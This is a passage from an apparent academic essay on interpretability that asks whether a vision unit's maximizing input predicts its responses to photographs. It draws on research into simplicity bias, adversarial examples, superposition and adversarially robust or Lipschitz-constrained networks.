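Even if training made every unit simple, the template reading could fail. Teney and colleagues measure complexity by how much the output rises and falls along a straight line between two training inputs. By this measure, a sudden jump from 0 to 1 is as simple as a gradual climb. A unit that outputs 1 when w·x exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise can therefore count as simple, but every image beyond the threshold ties for the maximum, so x* need not look like w.

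If we round the jump off slightly, x* points along w again and the user can rank photographs by their match to it. But x* is the same whether the threshold is at 10% or 90% of the best possible match, so the user can't tell from x* whether the unit is active on half of all photographs or on almost none. Even the coarse prediction requires looking at some activations on real images.

Extrapolating from x* can fail even when a unit has only a few linear pieces. Let f(x) be the larger of u·x and v·x, where u and v are perpendicular and u is slightly longer. This unit has two linear pieces and two templates, but x* matches only u. On a picture of v, the template reading predicts an activation of zero, while the real activation is almost as high as at x*. The CaffeNet unit that responds to both human and lion faces may be similar.

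A general preference for short descriptions doesn't determine a unit's output on other inputs either. Suppose a unit takes seven bits as input, and the search for its maximizing input returns 1000000. Three very short descriptions fit this result: "the first bit is 1", "exactly one bit is 1" and "the number of ones is odd". On the input 1110000, the first and third rules give 1 and the second gives 0. On 0000001, the first gives 0 and the others give 1. To predict the unit's output on these inputs, the user has to know which simple form the unit has.

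As with steepness, a simple output doesn't guarantee simple hidden units. The results about random networks should apply to hidden units at initialization, because a unit in the third layer, for example, is itself the output of a small random network. But training then changes the weights according to the final output, and Valle Pérez and colleagues and Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of only that output.

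Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, raise a more basic doubt about arguments from simplicity. Classical learning theory has theorems connecting simplicity to success on new data, but they are about classes of functions. If a class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, good performance on the training data will probably carry over to new data. Recent explanations of deep learning, including that of Mingard and colleagues, appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual function that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalization in the same way. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

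A person interpreting a unit is in a similar position, with x* as the only training example. Many functions fit it, and the person chooses the one that seems simplest. But a function's description length depends on the language used to describe it, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress. "Feathers" is one word in English but would take a very long program to define in terms of pixel values, and a texture that a network computes in a few steps may have no English name. A bias towards simple functions would support the reading "feathers" only if the unit were simple in roughly the language the person uses, and experiments that compress 128-bit tables can't establish that.

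### Straight search paths and human scores

Geirhos and colleagues ran a small, direct test of whether units with a simpler form are easier to interpret. They used 84 GoogLeNet units that already had human interpretability scores. These scores were based on how well people could tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones using feature visualizations. For each unit, the researchers ran 512 steps of activation maximization from each of the 20 ImageNet photographs that activate it most, and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps.

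A linear unit has the same gradient everywhere, so the angle is always zero. The angle ignores the gradient's length, so it is also zero for any increasing function of a weighted sum, however steep, and for a unit whose activation depends only on the distance to a stored picture. These are the units for which template matching works, so the measure fits the idea of a template better than the idea of a gentle slope.

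Units with smaller angles at the very start of the path tended to have higher human scores. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.36 (p = 0.001), which corresponds to about 13% of the variation in the ranks. Including more of the path weakened the correlation. Geirhos and colleagues looked at many path lengths, so the p-value for the opening steps probably overstates the strength of the result a little.

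They also measured how far the whole path strayed from the straight line between the photograph and the final image, as a fraction of that line's length. This deviation had no detectable relation to the human scores, with a correlation of 0.02 (p = 0.86). They call the evidence "very preliminary" and suggest training networks to be more linear to see whether that makes the units easier to interpret.

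The difference between the two measures matters for extrapolation because the opening steps stay close to a real photograph, while x* can be read as a template only if the unit keeps its simple form all the way from the photographs to x*. The results would be consistent with people doing better on units that behave simply around natural images, however those units behave further out.

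## Adversarial examples as evidence against local smoothness

Image classifiers have a weakness that seems to contradict Premise 1. Someone who can compute a network's gradients can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but the network gives it a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called these altered images adversarial examples and concluded that deep networks violate the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods, which predict the output for a new input from similar training examples.

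### The original experiment

Given a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes the network classify x + r as l, with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they minimized

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

instead. The loss is low when the network gives l a high probability, and c sets how much the size of the change matters. They adjusted c to find a small change that still produced the label l. They report that this worked for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied.

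"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measures the size of a change as its root mean square over all pixel values. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For an image with 150,528 values, that is a Euclidean distance of about 2.5, while two unrelated images are about 137 apart. AlexNet labelled all the altered images in the paper's illustration as ostriches.

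Random changes of similar size do far less. The table shows some of the results for handwritten digits from MNIST.

| Classifier | Adversarial change that brings accuracy to 0% | Error with random noise of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 0.062 | 5.0% |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 0.1 | 10.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 0% |

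The linear classifiers get 6.7% and 10% of the digits wrong even without noise, so the noise adds nothing to their errors. People can hardly read the digits with noise of size 1, but about half were still classified correctly. Szegedy and colleagues therefore described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" of very low probability. They suggested that these pockets may be like the rational numbers, which are arbitrarily close to every point but which a random draw almost never hits.

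### What the objection establishes

For a unit that ranges from 0 to 1, suppose that a change of length 2.5 can lower the activation by half. The unit's Lipschitz constant is then at least 0.2, so the Lipschitz bound guarantees an activation above the midpoint only within a distance of 2.5 from x*. Every image that close looks just like x* to a person, so this guarantee doesn't extend to any picture a user would want to ask about.

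This reasoning is valid, but the experiment doesn't quite establish its premise. A label changes when one logit overtakes another, and if the two are nearly equal, neither has to change much. Later attacks suggest larger changes. In one experiment in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. At that confidence, the logit for the wrong label exceeds every other logit by at least 3.7.

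The attacks also started from natural images, so they show that the unit is steep somewhere near photographs. That makes the global Lipschitz constant large, but the local constant around x* could be smaller.

### Why a linear unit is vulnerable

Szegedy and colleagues took adversarial examples as evidence that networks are erratic. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks are too linear.

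Take a linear unit f(x) = w·x + b and change every pixel value by ε, either up or down. The activation changes by w·η, where η is the list of changes. This is largest when every sign in η matches the sign of the corresponding weight, because every pixel then pushes the activation the same way. If m is the average size of a weight and d the number of inputs, the total is

ε·m·d.

With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero, and for weights of equal size the typical effect is ε·m·√d. The worst change therefore has √d times the effect of a typical one, or about 388 times for d = 150,528.

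To see how much that matters, let every weight be +1 or −1 and let ε be a single brightness step, 1/255. The worst change moves the activation by 150,528/255, or about 590, while a random one typically moves it by 1.5. If the pixel values of photographs varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the unit's activation would vary between photographs with a standard deviation of about 97. An invisible change can thus move the unit by six standard deviations, from the bottom of the range that photographs normally produce to the top. (Neighbouring pixels are in fact similar, which makes photographs vary more along coarse patterns of weights and less along fine ones. A unit with fine-grained weights is therefore more vulnerable than this figure suggests.)

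But this unit's activation varies smoothly, and the template formula predicts it correctly even on the adversarial example. So a unit can have adversarial examples even if it satisfies the simplicity and slow-variation versions of Premise 1 and allows perfect extrapolation from x*.

Whether the unit counts as steep depends on the range we compare the change with. The activation covers a range of 150,528 between the two most extreme images, and the change of 590 is only 0.4% of that. But the activations on photographs span a range only about as wide as the change. A Lipschitz constant that is small relative to the full range would therefore be of little use, because the activation could still cross the whole range of natural responses in one imperceptible step.

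Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated this with a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. The signs of the weights determine that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person wouldn't readily connect the resulting pattern with 3s or 7s. If a search limits each pixel value separately, this pattern is also the unit's maximizing input. The unit works well on natural inputs and is as simple as a unit can be, but someone looking at x* would probably not guess what it does.

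Deep networks aren't linear, so the account needs them to be approximately linear over the distance of the attack. The fast gradient sign method tests this. It computes the gradient of the training loss J once and moves every pixel by the same amount in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

If the function curved a lot over this distance, a single step based on the starting gradient should often fail. But one such step, equal in size to the smallest bit of an ordinary image file, changed GoogLeNet's classification of an ImageNet photograph. On CIFAR-10, single steps caused a convolutional network to misclassify 87.15% of images. The MNIST table also fits the account, since the linear classifier with weak weight decay was about as easy to fool as the networks with hidden layers.

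Adversarial examples near photographs are thus strong evidence against small Lipschitz constants but give little evidence about the function's frequencies, because a slow wave can be steep halfway down if it is tall enough. Adversarial examples at the peak would be evidence against slow variation. By the cosine bound, a unit that fell from its global maximum to the midpoint of its range within a distance of 2.5 would need frequencies of at least 0.1 oscillations per unit of distance.

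### Worst-case and typical-case smoothness

Typical-case smoothness would be enough for a user who wants to know how a unit responds to new photographs and doesn't expect anyone to have tampered with them. It means that the activation changes little under the kinds of change that occur between natural inputs, whereas worst-case smoothness requires the activation to change little under every change of a given size.

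The distinction came up early in work on reconstructing images from a network's internal activations. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes an apparent conflict. Early layers preserve enough information to recover the image, which suggests stability, yet adversarial changes can make the final output almost anything. The paper suggests both can be true because adversarial noise is very unlikely in natural images.

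Making a network smoother along random directions doesn't necessarily make it smoother along adversarial ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, and the fast gradient sign method still fooled it on 86.2% to 90.4% of digits, depending on the type of noise. Without noise in training, the method fooled it on 89.4%. In so many dimensions, a random change almost never has a large component along the adversarial direction, so training with noise rarely includes large changes in that direction.

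Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, found that average-case and worst-case robustness can move in opposite directions. They added a term to the training loss that raised or lowered class selectivity across the network. Class selectivity measures how much more strongly a hidden unit responds to one class than to the others. It equals (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its average on all other classes, so a unit that is active on only one class scores 1.

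Lowering selectivity in a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, raised accuracy on images with naturalistic corruptions from 13.5% to 17% but made the network more vulnerable to adversarial changes. Leavitt and Morcos also measured the length of each hidden unit's gradient with respect to the image, which varied more between images and between units in the more selective networks. Feature visualization seems best suited to strongly selective units, so we can't assume that such a unit's steepness at one image is representative of its steepness at others.

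A defender of extrapolation can therefore still appeal to typical-case smoothness, but it covers only part of the path from x* to a photograph. Adversarial attacks and activation maximization both follow the image gradient, but an attack starts from a photograph and stays close to it, while activation maximization can go much further. If harmful directions are too rare for random noise to hit, that supports assuming smoothness around photographs, which nobody chose for their effect on the unit, but much less so around x*, because the optimizer searches for exactly those directions.

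### Attacks on hidden units

Most of the results so far concern class outputs, but Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked the network's hidden layers directly. They took two natural images from different classes and searched for an imperceptible change to the first that made its activations in a chosen layer mimic those of the second. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they checked the result by turning the manipulated activations back into pictures, which resembled the second image.

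If an image's activations across a whole layer nearly match those of another photograph, units that are active on feathers can become active on an image in which a person sees no feathers. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses a similar method in which the target can be any list of activations, whether or not it comes from an image. In principle, someone could copy an image's own activations, set one unit to zero, and search for a nearby image that matches the edited list.

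Ordinary attacks on the label also change the network's internal representations. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) compared the representations of adversarial images with those of real ImageNet photographs. The great majority of the adversarial representations had moved closer to the class the attack aimed at, and many had moved away from their original class. So the vulnerability extends beyond the last layer, where a small difference between two logits decides the label.

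In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) asked whether an attack can succeed by targeting a single neuron in the last hidden layer. For each neuron, they calculated how much its activation must change to flip the label if all other neurons in the layer stay the same. This change is the correct logit's lead over another logit, divided by the difference between the neuron's weights to the two. They then searched near the original image for an image that gives the same output as this change would.

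Targeting the most sensitive neuron with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel fooled an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on 98.1% of images. The same attack with changes of up to 8/255 fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 34.1% of images. Targeting each of the 16 most sensitive neurons in turn fooled the CIFAR-10 network at least once on 99.9% of images, the same share as a standard attack on the whole output.

These success rates don't measure how much the neuron's activation changed. Suri and Evans counted changed labels, and their search matched the network's output, which many combinations of neuron activations can produce. About 100 of the 512 neurons in the CIFAR-10 network hardly varied across the dataset, and probably no input could change them by the calculated amounts, but targeting them still produced misclassifications. The experiment measures how strongly one neuron can affect the label, while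 extrapolation from x* depends on how strongly the input affects the neuron.

In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how attacks affect individual channels. For each channel of a ResNet-152, they marked the regions of each image where activation was in the channel's top 5% and recorded how much those regions changed under attack. They also scored how well the regions matched objects, parts, colours and other concepts that people had outlined in the images.

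The channels that changed most were generally more interpretable than randomly chosen ones. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in most comparisons and clearer in deeper layers. For instance, when an attack changed the predicted label from table lamp to studio couch, channels that detect lamps became less active and channels that detect sofas became more active. This makes sense because an attack on the label has to change the units that carry evidence about it. A user therefore can't avoid the problem by looking only at units with a clear interpretation.

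### Perturbing the maximizing input

All of these attacks start from natural images. To test a maximizing input the same way, one would start at x*, search for the small change that lowers the activation most, and record the activation as larger changes are allowed.

The activation at x* may be less sensitive to small changes than the activation at a photograph. At a flat-topped peak the gradient is zero, so the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. Even where f still slopes at x*, the fall may be relatively small. For the linear unit with weights of +1 and −1, the worst change of one brightness step per pixel lowers the activation by 590 at x*, the same as anywhere else. But the activation at x* is about 75,000 higher than on a plain mid-grey image, so the change removes less than 1% of that difference. Relative to its activation in each place, the unit is very stable around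 x* and very unstable around photographs.

An optimizer may well find a sharp, narrow peak, which would behave differently. To tell these cases apart, the test should also include random changes to x* and steps along straight lines from x* to photographs. A unit whose activation falls quickly only in the worst direction could still be predictable in the directions that matter to the user. If the activation falls just as quickly towards photographs that strongly activate the unit, x* provides little information about them. If it stays high under all small changes, that supports local smoothness around x*, but it may still fall long before the line reaches a photograph.

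### Explanations and what they imply for x*

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and the explanations have different consequences for a maximizing input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that networks use patterns that people can't recognize but that predict the label. Suppose we alter pictures of cats until a network calls them dogs, label them "dog", and train a second network on such examples. The labels would look wrong to a person, but networks trained this way learned to classify unaltered images correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, researchers who were at first sceptical replicated and extended the findings.

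This explanation fits the fact that adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data. When they altered digits to fool one network and amplified the change to a size of 0.1, the other network misclassified 43% of the altered digits. Random noise of the same size caused 2.7% errors. The two learned functions therefore agree to some extent even on strange inputs, as we would expect if similar data and a shared implicit bias shape them there.

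If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a noisy-looking x* may contain real information about the unit's response to photographs. A formula that compares x* with a new image pixel by pixel could use that information, as in the linear case, but a person couldn't, because the useful part looks like noise. The main obstacle to extrapolating from x* would then be human perception rather than a lack of smoothness.

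Another explanation is that adversarial changes leave the data manifold, where training has done little to constrain the network's response. Suppose a linear unit has one input that varies from 0 to 1 in the data, with a weight of 1, and 10,000 other inputs that are always 0. Training never changes the weights of those 10,000 inputs, so they keep their random initial values, say +0.1 or −0.1. The unit's output ranges from 0 to 1 on natural inputs. Changing each of the 10,000 inputs by 0.001, in the direction of its weight's sign, also raises the output by 1, although the total change has a length of only 0.1.

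The unused inputs make up 99% of the squared magnitude of this unit's maximizing input. A formula would still extrapolate perfectly, because natural inputs are 0 there and the static doesn't affect the comparison. A person would see almost nothing but static. If the unit were nonlinear, the static could also change its response to the one input that matters, so it might not be possible to derive a correct formula from x*, even for natural inputs.

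The most recent explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. On natural inputs few features are active at once, which keeps it small, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their contributions add up.

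Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making features rarer in the data increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable. They could not control superposition in a real image classifier, but in ResNet18 they found that adversarial images from a multi-step attack activated 351 sparse-autoencoder features in the last stage, compared with 126 for clean images. We would expect this from interference, although an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also activate more features on any unfamiliar input.

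In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks to report which of several groups of inputs has the largest sum, using a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there were groups. They could calculate the best attack in advance, and the attacks that a standard search found pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were groups, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

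These networks are linear from the inputs to the logits, which qualifies the account of Goodfellow and colleagues. In this task, many small changes to one group add up in the correct answer as well as in the network's answer. Without interference, a change large enough to alter the network's answer also alters the correct one. An adversarial example therefore requires a mismatch between the unit's function and the property it is supposed to detect, and a steep function alone doesn't create that mismatch.

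In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would change the logits of classes it didn't target. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer before the ten class outputs had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. In networks without such a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14, and it rose to 0.79 when strong weight decay made the networks use fewer dimensions. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They also expect attacks that exploit superposition to generally leave the data manifold, because natural inputs don't combine features the way these attacks do. The off-manifold and superposition explanations may therefore partly describe the same thing.

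Superposition would make a maximizing input x* misleading. Suppose a unit responds to the direction that represents feathers, and 1,000 other features each overlap with that direction by 0.1. If the search can set all the features independively but their total magnitude is fixed, it excites the unit most by activating each feature in proportion to its overlap, 1 for feathers and 0.1 for each of the others. Feathers then account for only 1/11 of the squared magnitude of x*, and the rest comes from features that barely affect the unit on photographs. One could look for this by passing x* through a sparse autoencoder and counting how many more features it activates than the photographs that excite the unit.

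## Networks trained to be smooth, and whether their maximizing inputs tell more

Ordinary training leaves image classifiers steep around photographs, but researchers can train or build smoother networks. Comparing the two kinds comes close to an experiment on Premise 1. If smoothness makes a maximizing input x* informative, users should predict a unit's activations from x* better in a smoother network than in an ordinary one with the same architecture.

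### Two ways to enforce smoothness

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training assumes an attacker who can move each image by up to a distance ε, and looks for the weights with the lowest average loss after the worst such move:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ],

where x is a training image, y its label and δ the attacker's change. The inner maximum has no simple formula, so every training step includes an attack. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used ε = 3 with pixel values from 0 to 1. They took seven gradient steps of length 0.5 towards a higher loss, pulled the image back whenever it went past the limit, and then updated the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Researchers call a network trained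 this way robust.

The robustness is only partial, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.13% of photographs correctly, but only 0.13% after attacks of up to length 3. The robust version classified 57.90% correctly before the attacks and 35.16% after, so the attacks still succeeded on about four in ten of the photographs it otherwise got right.

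The architecture of a Lipschitz-constrained network limits how fast its output can change with its input. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either. For example, a layer whose weights form an orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, which preserves all distances. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that one forward pass is enough to certify such a network's robustness. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference between two logits changes by at most √2 per unit of distance the input moves. If the top logit leads by m, no change to the input smaller than m/√2 can alter the label.

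Until recently, Lipschitz-constrained networks were hard to scale. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained versions with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. They report up to 8% higher certified accuracy than earlier versions for input changes of length 1. *LiST* (2026) notes that certified defences have usually fixed the Lipschitz constant at 1, and that dividing the logits by a number has the same effect as changing the constant. So any value of the constant is informative only relative to the range of the unit's activations.

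### How far the limits reach

Adversarial training constrains the loss only near each training image. The table compares the distances involved, for images of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1.

| Distance | Length |
|---|---|
| Change for which Hu and colleagues report the 8% gain | 1 |
| Change allowed in training by Engstrom and colleagues | 3 |
| Change of 4/255 in every pixel value, another training limit | 6.1 |
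| Distance between two unrelated images | 137 |
| Furthest that Engstrom and colleagues' search for x* could travel | 200 |

The last figure comes from a search of 200 steps of length 1. The path probably bends, so x* should end up at a distance of less than 200 from the starting image.

Training with ε = 3 covers only the last 2% of a straight line from x* to a photograph 137 away. Even there, the constraint is looser than the Lipschitz bound requires. A unit that loses a tenth of its range over a distance of 3 falls by 0.033 of its range per unit of distance, about nine times the rate of 0.0036 that would keep it above its midpoint over the whole line.

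In a Lipschitz-constrained network, the limit on how fast outputs can change holds everywhere, including around x*. But with a constant of 1, a logit may still change by 137 between x* and the photograph, while a lead of only 1.4 over the other logits is enough to certify a label against input changes of length 1. Unless the logits vary by hundreds between photographs, the bound allows a unit's activation to drop by its entire natural range between x* and the photograph.

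Adversarial training can still have effects beyond the distance it directly constrains. Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph to bring its activations in the last hidden layer close to those of a second, unrelated photograph. In an ordinary network, a small change was enough. In the robust network, it took changes much larger than the ε of 3 used in training. They measured the remaining mismatch relative to the size of the second photograph's activations, so rescaling the units can't explain the result. Training seems to have made the hidden units less steep as well, over distances longer than ε, even though its objective depends only on the network's output.

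### Recognizable maximizing inputs

Robust training also changes what activation maximization finds. Engstrom and colleagues ran the search on units in the last hidden layer without any image prior. In an ordinary network, the result often resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns that people couldn't interpret. In the robust network, the search produced recognizable features, and a given unit produced the same concept whether the search started from noise or from a photograph. When the search started from a photograph and was stopped early, it added the feature to the picture, for example by giving an animal stripes or red limbs.

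These results support Premise 2 better than the agreement between random starts that Erhan and colleagues saw in 2009. Photographs and noise are very different starting points, so the searches are less likely to have all reached the same minor peak just because they began close together. The search also needed no image prior, which strengthens the support.

Adversarial training with one attack step per image instead of seven takes less computation and still produces the effect. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that the pictures were slightly less complex with one step, but still recognizable and consistent across random starts, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise.

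### Robustness away from the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation. At a natural image, any small change splits into a part along the data manifold, such as a slight shift of the camera, and a part perpendicular to it, such as added static. The gradient splits in the same way. If the network barely responds to perpendicular changes, the perpendicular part of the gradient is small, and a step along the gradient keeps the image looking natural. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random changes, a weak response to perpendicular changes is equivalent to a small perpendicular part of the gradient.

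Srinivas and colleagues explain why adversarial training would reduce sensitivity mainly off the manifold, even though it doesn't distinguish between these directions. A classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold, such as those that separate cats from dogs. Making the network insensitive to those changes would increase the classification loss, while making it insensitive to static would not.

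For example, penalizing the gradient of the earlier linear unit, which had one useful input and 10,000 unused ones, would shrink the weights on the unused inputs towards zero without affecting accuracy. The unit's x* would then show almost only the useful input instead of static.

To test the explanation, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 using several methods of enforcing smoothness, each at many strengths. They estimated the directions of the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no enforcement, the networks were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than along it. As enforcement increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

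They also measured how image-like the networks' gradients were by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, an image generator whose gradients indicate how to make a picture more typical of its class. The similarity rose with enforcement up to an intermediate level, then declined. So the gradients were most image-like in networks that ignored off-manifold changes but still responded to changes along the manifold.

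This suggests that the smoothness in Premise 1 is the wrong kind. A small Lipschitz constant limits the slope equally in all directions, but the benefit seems to come from being flat in some directions and not in others. But Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces this pattern. Their equivalence theorem also covers only tiny changes around natural images, so it can explain why the search starts in a natural-looking direction, but not why x* still looks recognizable up to 200 steps later.

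### From recognizable pictures to predictions

A natural-looking x* does not necessarily predict a unit's activations better than an unnatural-looking one. If a unit has two templates, x* could be a convincing picture of one without showing the other. Engstrom and colleagues report that the concepts in their maximizing inputs also appear in the test photographs that activate the same units most, and illustrate this with two randomly chosen units. This is encouraging, but it covers only each unit's highest activations, and the reader has to judge the match by eye.

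Geirhos and colleagues measured activations in a ResNet50 trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. In ordinary networks, feature visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The gap was smaller in the robust network, so the activation at x* is a better guide to how strongly photographs can activate the unit. For some units, a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the visualization, so the search had missed the unit's true maximum.

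The robust network's visualizations were still easy to tell apart from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues had trained a small classifier that separated GoogLeNet's visualizations from natural images with 99.49% accuracy. The same classifier reached 99.19% on the robust ResNet50's visualizations. The two networks' visualizations must therefore share some features that distinguish them from photographs, however recognizable the robust network's look to people. So we can't treat a recognizable x* as just another natural input when we apply Premise 3. The visualizations can still be informative, since a picture of a linear unit's weights is informative and is also easy to distinguish from a photograph.

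We can settle whether smoothness helps only by testing people's predictions. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports such a test, which included a robust ResNet-50. People used feature visualizations to judge which of two photographs activates a unit more strongly. As we would expect from Premise 1, they did significantly better on the robust network's units than on an ordinary ResNet-50's.

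The robust network also scored significantly higher with visualizations than every other network in the comparison except GoogLeNet, which had no adversarial training. Enforced smoothness therefore isn't the only way to get relatively informative pictures. GoogLeNet may have had an advantage, though, because researchers developed feature visualization mainly on it. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to compensate by adjusting the search for each unit. Even for the robust network, real photographs that strongly activate a unit helped people far more than visualizations did.

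It is also unclear whether smoothness itself caused the improvement. Adversarial training changes which features a network uses, because it discourages reliance on patterns that a small change to the input can erase. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that ordinary networks use predictive patterns people can't recognize, an adversarially trained network would stop using many of them. People might then predict a robust unit better because it responds to something they can recognize, even if its activation falls as quickly away from the peak as an ordinary unit's does. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to make networks ignore the changes that people ignore.

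One could separate these explanations by replacing the person with a formula that compares x* with new images. If the units have become more predictable as functions, the formula should also do better on the robust network. If the gain comes only from human recognition, the formula should do about equally well on both networks.

Two studies from 2025 provide indirect evidence. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) examined networks used to predict brain responses to images and identified the small image changes that affect each network most. The directions of these changes were almost unrelated across ordinary networks, even though the networks predicted brain responses equally well. The directions of robust networks overlapped more with each other, but only modestly with those of ordinary networks. Robust training thus seems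 to push different networks towards more similar functions. A user would need similarity of this kind to rely on one decoder for many units, although overlapping directions around an image provide little evidence about activations far from it.

The other study, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), went beyond the single maximizing input. It searched for images that keep a unit's activation high while differing as much as possible from a reference image in the activations of a chosen earlier layer, then asked people to classify them. People did relatively poorly on the ordinary network's maximizing inputs. The robust network's images were easier to recognize, and other networks also classified them more accurately, so the advantage isn't limited to human vision. But when the search varied deeper layers, people found the robust network's images harder to recognize, and its lead over the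 ordinary network shrank. A robust unit can apparently be highly active on images that look little like its class, which a user who has seen only a recognizable x* would have no reason to expect.

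## Maximizing inputs that lie far from natural images

Without an image prior or a robust network, the search for a maximizing input x* usually ends at an image that resembles no photograph. This is a problem for Premise 3, which requires that the natural inputs of interest either lie near x* or be related to it by the form of the unit's function. Training constrains the function mainly on and near the data manifold, so a high activation far from it may be largely an accident of the weights.

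### Searches without an image prior

The noisy image that the search produced for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output is typical. Nguyen and colleagues call such results "rubbish" or "fooling" examples. Starting from a photograph instead of a random image doesn't solve the problem, because the search can easily end at an adversarial example, which still looks like the original photograph.

According to Zhu and Cangelosi, the noise comes from the gradient, which often has large high-frequency components, while natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Each optimization step adds some of the gradient to the image, so fine-grained patterns build up.

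Training can leave such components in place because fine patterns vary little between photographs, much like the unused inputs of the linear unit discussed earlier. Suppose a linear unit gives weight 1 to a coarse pattern and weight 3 to a fine pattern, but the fine pattern varies a hundredth as much between photographs as the coarse one. The fine pattern then hardly affects the training loss, yet it makes up 90% of the squared magnitude of x*.

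Zhu and Cangelosi also cite evidence that some fine patterns help networks classify photographs, so a noisy x* may mix useful patterns with accidental ones.

### The selection effect

A further problem with nonlinear units is that a search for the maximum keeps the best of many inputs, so it tends to end wherever the activation happens to be unusually high.

Suppose a unit's activation reaches 1 on photographs of feathers and stays near 0 on other photographs. Training has not determined its activation on static. Suppose also that its activations on different static images are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Only about three in 100,000 static images then exceed 1, so someone who tried a few would conclude that the unit does not respond to static. The table shows how the typical highest activation rises as a search covers more static images.

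| Independent static images | Typical highest activation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.21 |

With a million candidates, x* is a static image that activates the unit more strongly than any photograph of feathers. It isn't typical of static images either, since their average activation is 0. If training had kept the standard deviation down to 0.1, the best of the million would reach only 0.48, and x* would show feathers. The outcome depends on how tightly training constrains activations on off-manifold inputs and on how many of those inputs the search can reach. Gradient ascent finds high values far more efficiently than random sampling, so the effect is stronger for gradient ascent than the table suggests.

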